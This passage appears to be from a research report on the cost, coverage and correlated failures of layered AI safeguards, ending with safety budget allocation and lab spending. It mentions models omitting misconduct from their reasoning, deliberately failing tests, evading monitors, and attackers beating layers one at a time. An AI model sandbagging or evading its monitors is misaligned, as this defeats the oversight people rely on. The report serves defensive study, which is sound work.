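| OpenAI's monitoring (outputs) | Missing, including the price of the two-week pause | Roughly 20% of monitored inference (measured) | Missing | Models can leave misconduct out of their reasoning |

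The fixed cost is missing for four cases, all from large companies, and is unlikely to be small. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, needed thousands of hours of testing by outside attackers.

The converted per-use figures are probably too low because they include only arithmetic and leave out server delays like those Alfano and colleagues measured.

The percentages of blocked requests aren't comparable either. Google reports 0.7% on a test set with the probe acting alone, while Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% on live traffic after a second classifier had checked the suspicious cases.

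A fixed cost and a per-use cost can share a scale if both are in FLOPs. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and their model needs about 1.38 × 10¹⁰ to generate a token. A safeguard that ran alongside that model would use as much computation as the filter after:

- At 20% of generation: 2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ (0.2 × 1.38 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 95 billion tokens.
- At 1% of generation: 2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ (0.01 × 1.38 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.9 trillion tokens.

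Both counts leave out idle chip time, which made up most of the filter's bill.

### Which threats each stage covers

Coverage concerns whether a safeguard works against a threat at all, so a "yes" below doesn't mean that it works reliably.

| Stage | Misuse of a hosted model | Misuse of downloaded or stolen weights | Dangerous knowledge found by search | Misbehaviour by the model | Threat discovered after release |
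|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Weights | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Activations | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Filtering training data helps against misuse only where the harm depends on specialist facts. It protects both published and stolen weights, though retraining can undo much of that protection. This matters to a company like Anthropic, whose classifiers would not be attached to a stolen model. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data partly addresses misbehaviour.

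**Weights.** A little further training undoes refusals and circuit breakers, so on their own they would be rated "no" for downloaded weights. The rating is "partly" because developers can leave removable modules out of the weights they publish. When a model can search, circuit breaking works better than leaving out a module. It can stop the model from using a document in its prompt, whereas a model without the module can still read about the subject. A developer can retrain a hosted model against a new threat but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

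**Activations.** A model has to process whatever a search tool returns, so a probe can check the retrieved text too. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the probe or steering vector. Probes are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring for misbehaviour, but Alfano and colleagues tested only misuse directed by users. They consider it an open question whether probes would withstand a model that tries to evade them, particularly if developers also train the model on the probe's scores.

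Measures at the input and output stage cover misbehaviour only partly. Anthropic's classifiers check only for misuse. OpenAI's monitors look for misbehaviour but rarely catch a model that fails a test on purpose.

### How long an update takes

A developer who changes a data filter has to pretrain the model again. EleutherAI's filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, and its 15,632 chip-hours of training would take about eight days on the same chips. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on 1,024 processors before post-training began. Documents about good AI behaviour are an exception, because a developer can add them late in pretraining.

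Post-training that Olmo model took nine days, which is a reasonable estimate for fully revising its behaviour. A narrow fix can take much less time. Adding a removable module takes longer if it requires another pretraining run.

A steering vector takes seconds to compute and a probe takes up to two hours to train, but preparing the examples they need takes longer. Alfano and colleagues note that each new kind of harm needs its own training data, clear policy and evaluations. They hope to build probes that accept a written description of what to detect, which would remove the retraining, but nobody has yet shown that such probes stay accurate and use little compute.

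Written policies like those OpenAI's reasoning monitor uses are the quickest to change because, unlike Anthropic's classifiers, they don't need retraining. Fable 5 returned with a retrained classifier 19 days after its suspension, but export controls also affected the return date, so the retraining may have taken much less time.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

No stage covers everything, so developers combine them. The usual argument is that their miss rates multiply. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

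Misses are often not independent. Score each attack 1 if a safeguard misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the correlation between the two safeguards' scores. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With both rates at 0.1, the square root is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09r.

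| Correlation r | Both miss | Second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, the second safeguard still nearly halves the number of successful attacks, but 5.5 times as many get through as the multiplication predicts.

The error from wrongly assuming that failures are independent grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they coincide perfectly.

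Real stacks probably lie between these extremes, with some attacks defeating every layer for the same reason. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling high-risk AI systems, shows that adding layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of these attacks. If 2% of attacks defeat every layer and each layer independently misses 10% of the rest, two layers miss 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3.0% of all attacks. Five layers miss 2.001%, so the last three remove only about one percentage point.

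### Studies of safeguards failing together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that approve or block an AI agent's actions, and it closely matches the worked example. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

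Pairing a judge with a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge alone, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%. Yang found little gain from choosing judges made by different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

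A safeguard's own accuracy therefore poorly predicted how much protection it added. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth, but any three of the judges together would already have stopped every additional action it caught. Independence isn't enough either, since the rule layer missed 53% of a set of actions that the original rules weren't written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks of safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. When they attacked six safeguards one at a time, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of them. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The strongest safeguard alone let through 65%, so stacking reduced the figure by 8 percentage points instead of the 18 expected from the individual attacks. Adding a separate 8-billion-parameter guard model cut the share that got through to 2%, about the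 same as with the guard model alone.

The full stack of seven layers also refused more harmless requests than separate tests of the layers suggested. In those tests, 60 of 100 harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Some layers change the prompt or the answer, so later layers receive text that wasn't in their own tests. A developer can't calculate the false-positive rate of such a stack from the layers' individual rates.

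The researchers also ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the overlap seems to arise because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so a test set with a different mix of easy and hard requests could give a different r for the same two safeguards.

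Safeguards can also fail together because they read the same evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small language models decide whether to approve payments, with each model reading one of three sources. Forged evidence fooled only the models that read it. A rule requiring approval from models reading at least two different sources was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, but it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the vote-counting rule.

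The source rule failed under one attack, which left approvals only from readers of one source, so the rule would have blocked a correct payment. Adding a fixed rule engine, which persuasive text cannot influence, solved this for the attacks in the study. Payments suit this approach unusually well because a company can check them against independent records. OpenAI's monitors may not have several independent records to check, and METR's discovery of forged transcripts after the Hugging Face incident suggests how one altered log could mislead every layer that reads it.

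Anthropic's probe and classifier worked better together because they had different weaknesses. So did EleutherAI's filter and circuit breaker, although a combined attack defeated that pair.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques, including RLHF and methods that act on activations, against seven general failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, and they tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes. One failure mode is unwillingness to pay for safety. A company that cuts costs could weaken several layers of protection at once, and tests against attackers would not predict this.

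### Attackers don't choose at random

All these rates are averages over a set of attacks, but a determined attacker doesn't choose from that set at random. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocked every attack of one kind and none of another. A test set split equally between the two kinds would give a miss rate of 50%, which would understate the risk from an attacker who knew which kind to use.

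The guard model was the strongest layer in that study, but how well it worked also depended on the attacker. It let through 3% of one family of attacks and 19% of another, even though the attacker using the second family had a thirtieth of the search budget.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 18% if the joint miss rate is 1%, and 68% if it is 5.5%. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, and the average miss rate is then almost useless as a measure of protection against that person.

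Layers lose even more of their value if an attacker can work on them separately. If two independent safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, an attacker needs an average of 100 random attempts to get past both at once. If the attacker can tell when each one has failed and combine the two successes, the average falls to 20 attempts, 10 for each safeguard. Yang's tests didn't include attackers who adapt, so the encouraging 1.3% for a judge and a rule layer applies only to attacks like those in the test.

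### Why the cases resist ranking

The results can't be compared directly because the models differ too much in size. Shilov and colleagues tested removable weights on a 254-million-parameter model, EleutherAI used a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic and Google don't disclose the size of theirs. In some experiments filtering was more effective on larger models, but retraining a larger model took proportionally less text, so it is unclear even which way to adjust the results for size.

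The studies also measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted correct answers to a quiz, Kramár and colleagues counted missed prompts, and Anthropic, in its bounty, counted attacks that got detailed answers to most of eight questions. Even within one study, the result can depend heavily on the measure chosen. Rathi and Radford, for example, reported both a 7,000-fold slowdown and a 13-fold gain over RMU in resistance to retraining.

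The definition of a miss can change the ranking. One of Yang's judges often referred doubtful actions to a human. With those referrals counted as catches, it missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rose to 9.8%, an ordinary result, when they weren't counted as catches.

The adversaries in these tests included researchers who retrained a downloaded model, bounty hunters who typed prompts, and a model told to evade its monitor. No adversary faced all eight safeguards. A low success rate may mean that the safeguard was strong or that the attack was weak, and usually only the team that ran the test knows how much effort went into the attack.

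In most of the eight cases, the team that tested the safeguard also built it. Developers have better access than outsiders, but they choose the test, the cut-off and the baseline. Outside tests have sometimes given very different results, as one test of circuit breaking did when it assumed access to the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, because they tested filtering and circuit breaking on the same architecture with the same questions. Even then, the better method depended on the test.

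## Dividing a fixed safety budget

A laboratory has to spend money on safeguards before a fair ranking of them exists. It faces several threats with a limited budget and only rough estimates of how much each safeguard helps. Economists have a standard way to set out this choice.

Let Hᵢ be the expected harm from threat i if the laboratory does nothing, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Let xⱼ be the spending on safeguard j, and rᵢ the fraction of threat i's harm that remains with all the safeguards running. The laboratory wants to

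minimise Σ Hᵢ × rᵢ(x₁, x₂, …) while keeping Σ xⱼ within the budget B

Each xⱼ is a fixed cost F plus a per-use cost v times the number of uses Q, or F + vQ. Each rᵢ depends on all the xⱼ together, because a second layer helps only with attacks that the first one misses.

### Equalising the last dollar

Suppose the last dollar spent on classifiers prevents $5 of expected harm, and the last dollar spent on post-training prevents $2. Moving a dollar from post-training to classifiers then prevents about $3 more harm at no extra cost. As the laboratory keeps moving money, each further dollar usually does less for the classifiers, and each dollar taken from post-training does more damage. The laboratory should stop when the two effects are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of safeguards, so for each one that gets any money,

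harm prevented by its last dollar = λ

where λ is the same number throughout. A safeguard whose first dollar would prevent less than λ gets nothing. λ is also the harm that one more dollar of budget would prevent, which makes it useful in arguing for a larger budget.

The rule is about what the next dollar would achieve, not what the average dollar has achieved. Refusal training may have prevented most of a model's misuse and still be the wrong place to spend the next dollar. Yang's extra rules for cloud services, for example, made one layer more accurate but added nothing to a stack with three judges.

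### When a filter costs as much as a classifier

Fixed and per-use costs draw on the same budget, so it helps to know when they are equal. If a filter costs a share f of training compute, and a classifier adds an overhead o to inference, the costs match when

inference compute ÷ training compute = f ÷ o

For EleutherAI's filter, at 0.83% of training compute, and Anthropic's newer and older classifiers:

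- 1% overhead: 0.0083 ÷ 0.01 = 0.83.
- 23.7% overhead: 0.0083 ÷ 0.237 = 0.035.

The filter therefore uses less total compute than the newer classifiers only after the model has used about five-sixths as much compute answering requests as it used in training. It uses less than the older classifiers almost immediately. EleutherAI's model would reach the five-sixths point after generating the 1.9 trillion tokens worked out earlier. A billion users who each received 1,000 tokens a day would pass that total in two days.

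The answer changes if the developer counts chip time instead of arithmetic. EleutherAI's filtering took 18% as much chip time as training, which raises the ratios to 18 and 0.76. This comparison is biased against the filter, because the classifier overheads leave out server delays and the filter's share would be much smaller for a larger model.

The filter and the classifiers cover different threats, so they may prevent different amounts of harm even when they cost the same, which happens when inference compute is 0.83 times training compute. If the classifiers prevented four times as much harm as the filter, the filter would be better value only once inference compute exceeded 3.3 times training compute (4 × 0.83).

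### Three developers with 100 units each

The rule is easier to judge with numbers, though these are invented. One developer releases open weights, another serves a billion users, and the third runs powerful agents inside the company. Each has 100 units to divide between five activities. The assumptions are:

- Each developer faces 1,000 points of expected harm without safeguards. The table below divides the points by the activity that could prevent them.
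- The five pools of harm don't overlap, so post-training can't prevent a point that belongs to monitoring.
- Spending x on a pool of W points leaves W ÷ (1 + x/s), where s is the spending that halves the harm. The next halving takes twice as much again.
- s is 5 units, except for the provider's classifiers and the third developer's monitoring. Those have to run on a very large volume of text, so s is 20.
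- Users can leave classifiers out of the open model, and the third developer has no outside customers, so neither has any harm that classifiers could prevent.
- Developers can buy any amount of each activity, and their estimates are correct.

Under these assumptions, the last unit spent on a pool prevents Ws ÷ (s + x)² points. Setting this equal to λ for every pool gives

x = (100 + Σs) × √(Ws) ÷ Σ√(Ws) − s

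where the sums cover the pools that receive money. Each cell shows the harm in points, then the spending in units:

| Activity | Open weights | A billion users | Internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 450 → 38 | 50 → 6 | 100 → 12 |
| Post-training | 200 → 23 | 250 → 20 | 300 → 24 |
| Probes and classifiers against misuse | 0 → 0 | 400 → 44 | 0 → 0 |
| Monitoring for misbehaviour | 50 → 9 | 150 → 15 | 400 → 46 |
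| Research and evaluation | 300 → 30 | 150 → 15 | 200 → 18 |
| Harm left | 149 | 273 | 246 |

The open-weight developer has a large pool for research and evaluation because it can't recall a model after release and has to find faults beforehand. The totals in the last row don't show which developer is safest, since a point of harm may not mean the same thing for each developer.

Now change one assumption. Suppose the provider puts a probe in front of its classifiers, as Anthropic did, and the spending needed to halve the harm falls from 20 units to 5. Everything else stays the same:

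| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6 | 8 |
| Post-training | 20 | 24 |
| Probes and classifiers against misuse | 44 | 32 |
| Monitoring for misbehaviour | 15 | 18 |
| Research and evaluation | 15 | 18 |
| Harm left | 273 | 182 |

The provider spends 12 fewer units on classifiers, yet the harm remaining in the pool that classifiers address falls from 125 points to 54. The other activities also benefit because they share the 12 units saved.

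A safeguard's share of the budget is therefore a poor guide to what it achieves. If the classifiers cost ten times their original price, the best plan would give them 33 units, almost the same as after the price cut, but they would remove only 14% of the harm in their pool.

### Where the rule breaks down

The plan gives the provider's data filter 6 units, but a developer can't always buy a small part of a filter. It may need labelled documents, a trained classifier and a new pretraining run before it gets any benefit. Suppose a useful filter costs at least 25 units. The provider should then skip it, because buying it would leave 302 points of harm and skipping it would leave 289. The minimum doesn't affect the open-weight developer, which already spends 38 units on its filter. When measures are all-or-nothing, a developer has to compare whole plans, because spending one more dollar on part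 of a measure has no meaningful effect.

Some safeguards work only together, such as an alarm and the team that responds to it. Suppose the alarm costs 20 units, the team costs 10, and together they would prevent 90 points of harm that nothing else could. Each prevents nothing when tested alone, so the rule would fund neither. But the pair is worth buying, because taking 30 units from the provider's other activities would add 74 points of harm.

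A mandatory minimum overrides this calculation. If a regulator required the provider to spend 30 units on monitoring instead of 15, the provider's own estimate of expected harm would rise from 273 to 290. The requirement could still be sensible, because a company has reasons to underestimate harms that fall on other people. Minimums also guard against a plan that looks good on average but leaves a small chance of catastrophe.

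The harm estimates are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has a reliable figure for the expected harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. If the third developer puts the harm that monitoring could prevent at 400 points and the true figure is 1,600, it should have spent 69 units on monitoring, not 46. The mistake leaves 608 points of harm instead of 546, or 11% more. With the right estimate, the developer could have limited harm to the same 608 points on a budget of 86 units, so an evaluation that corrected the error would have been worth up to 14 units.

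A fourfold mistake led to an error of only 11%, which is encouraging, but that result depends on the smooth curve and on the developer having funded some monitoring. If the developer had estimated that harm at zero, it would have funded no monitoring and all 1,600 points would remain.

### How large the budget should be

Fixing the budget in advance leaves out the question of its size. Companies face the same problem with computer security, where the best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, a firm has a set of information to protect. Let v be the probability of a breach without further investment, L the loss from a breach, and S(z) the probability of a breach after the firm invests z. The firm chooses z to maximise

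[v − S(z)] × L − z

The firm should keep investing until the next dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar. This is the last-dollar rule with λ = 1, because the firm can also keep the money.

For two broad classes of the function S, the best investment never exceeds vL ÷ e, or about 37% of the expected loss. A firm with a 40% chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $4 million, so it should spend at most about $1.5 million. The limit is lower for the curve in the three worked budgets. With an expected loss of E, the best investment is √(Es) − s, which is never more than a quarter of E. Any spending beyond the best investment costs more than the losses it prevents.

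According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% figure to many more functions, but Willemson and Hausken found others for which it fails. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the attacker doesn't react. In models where the attacker also chooses how much to invest, the defender's best investment can be well above what their approach predicts.

The ceiling is also hard to apply to AI because L is only the firm's own loss. If a model caused $1 billion of expected harm and its developer bore a tenth of it, the ceiling would be $37 million for the developer and $370 million for society. No company could pay for the damage from a harm such as a pandemic, so its own losses are a bad guide to how much it should spend, and the model's method is more useful than its percentage.

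### Four views on what to fund first

People who disagree about priorities often disagree about one of the quantities in these calculations.

Spending on data-stage prevention first makes sense only if attackers can't easily restore the knowledge it keeps out of the model. EleutherAI's results support this assumption for attackers who lack suitable text, but much less for those who have it.

For preventing misbehaviour, at least, OpenAI puts alignment first. Monitors don't have to catch misbehaviour that an aligned model never attempts, and the cost of alignment training is mostly fixed. OpenAI also values monitoring, partly because it shows where alignment needs improving. Putting alignment first assumes that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, but this check relies on the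 same assumption. The assumption may not hold for Astra, which often suspects that it is being tested.

Wei prefers to put adaptable classifiers first for chemical and biological misuse. This works only if the company hosts the model and learns of a new attack before the attack does serious harm. A bounty helps only if whoever finds a jailbreak reports it rather than keeping it secret, and for the worst harms even one successful attack may be unacceptable.

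The argument for funding safeguards at every stage is that no single stage covers every threat. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. For loss of control, he lists careful training, the ability to look inside a model, and willingness to hold it back. He doesn't suggest how to divide money between these. Layers are worth their cost only if they fail for different reasons, and tests of real multi-layer systems have found that the layers often fail together.

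The three worked budgets can't prove the case for layers, because they assume what supporters of layers need to show, which is that the five pools of harm don't overlap. That assumption is why the budgets spread money widely. If two activities could prevent the same harm, it might be better to fund only the cheaper one.

Supporters of filters and supporters of classifiers disagree less once it is clear whether the developer hosts the model. The conflict between alignment and monitoring is harder to resolve, because both apply to the same internal agents and neither side can yet measure how much harm remains after the other's method is applied.

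### What laboratories report spending

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superalignment, its programme for controlling AI far more capable than people, over four years. Fortune (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received that compute. The team got far less, through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Tech Brew, citing later reporting by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

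The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The base was fixed at the compute secured by July 2023, so the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would have shrunk as the company grew, even if the promise had been kept in full. If the team received 5 units a year while OpenAI's total use started at 100 units a year and doubled annually, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth.

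Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, and that research led by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, and safety work's share of all compute, not just research compute, would be lower than 6%. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

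Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public helps with the conversion. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, takes from it that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% therefore went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% counted as research, safety's 6% would be

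0.06 × 73% ≈ 4.4% of all compute

The true share is probably somewhat lower, because free users account for part of the 73%. By the same method, classifiers that add 1% to the cost of serving paying customers would use about 0.3% of all compute, so Anthropic may use more than ten times as much compute on safety research as on running its classifiers. But the 1% figure comes from the classifiers for CBRN weapons, and the broader set used on the Fable models could add more than that.

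For the safety share, Gan uses a figure for one week of 2026 rather than one from the financial accounts, which suggests that the accounts contain no better figure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does describe a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. The filing was written to attract investors, so it may understate what the company would do.

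Outside estimates don't show safety spending either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers use for research and development and for inference, but it doesn't separate out safety in either category. The published figures also don't show how any company divides safety spending between data, weights, activations and outputs, so nobody can compare them with the worked budgets line by line. One available comparison is with a target from 2024, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's 6%.

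### What counts as safety spending

Any such comparison depends on what a company counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could put that training under either heading.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule for regular public disclosures. Research counts as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Their example of a disclosure, which doesn't describe a real company, has these shares:

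| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The classifiers' 4% is a 19% overhead on the 21% that serves customers, which is close to OpenAI's figures for safety reasoning and monitoring.

Auditing such small shares would be difficult. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than all the compute used for classifiers. The disclosure would still show whether a company had cut its capability research from 64% to 20%, which is closer to its intended purpose.

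Evaluation competes for the same money, and it needs staff as well as compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Other developers and the public learn less from an evaluation when they can't see its evidence, so some of the benefit is limited to the company that hosted it.

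Evaluation also prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result. In the worked example, correcting a fourfold error was worth up to 14 units only because the developer then moved money into monitoring. Even an accurate test is worth much less if its result can't change a release, a training plan or a budget.

### Where extra safety compute should come from

To increase its safety budget, a laboratory has to take compute from customers or from capability research. Gan models this choice during a period of rapid AI progress. The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed.

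Taking a unit of compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't slow progress. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also delays better models and leaves the laboratory exposed for longer to the risks of each level it has already reached. The better source is the one that removes more risk for each unit of service lost.

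The answer depends heavily on how much compute already goes to research. When research has a large share, losing one percentage point hardly slows it. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from research gives up less than taking it from customers whenever research's share exceeds about 64%, even if customers could use all the compute that research would eventually free. The 73% from Anthropic's filing is above that threshold, but it includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

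Extra safety research has diminishing returns in this model. Half of what the laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore increases the rate of learning by only

½ × (√2 − 1) ≈ 21%

In Gan's analysis, devoting more compute to safety early lowers risk further than devoting a constant share, for the same total loss of customer services. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Moving a constant 14.8% of compute from customer services to safety lowers the chance to 58%. Starting with more than a third of all compute and then reducing the share lowers it to 51%. The early approach works better because the knowledge gained protects against all the later danger, and because customers lose less when models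 are still weak and compute is scarce. These probabilities depend on the scenario's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but the early approach also does better when the starting risk is 25%, which falls to 14%.

Gan tested the effect of committing to a fixed share before knowing which safety research works, under 13 assumptions about how that research behaves. In the ten where safety work didn't also improve capabilities, committing in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with choosing the best tested share afterwards. When safety work did improve capabilities, the difference could reach 5.9 points at the main budget under the baseline assumptions, because the regulator could have required more safety research than it did.
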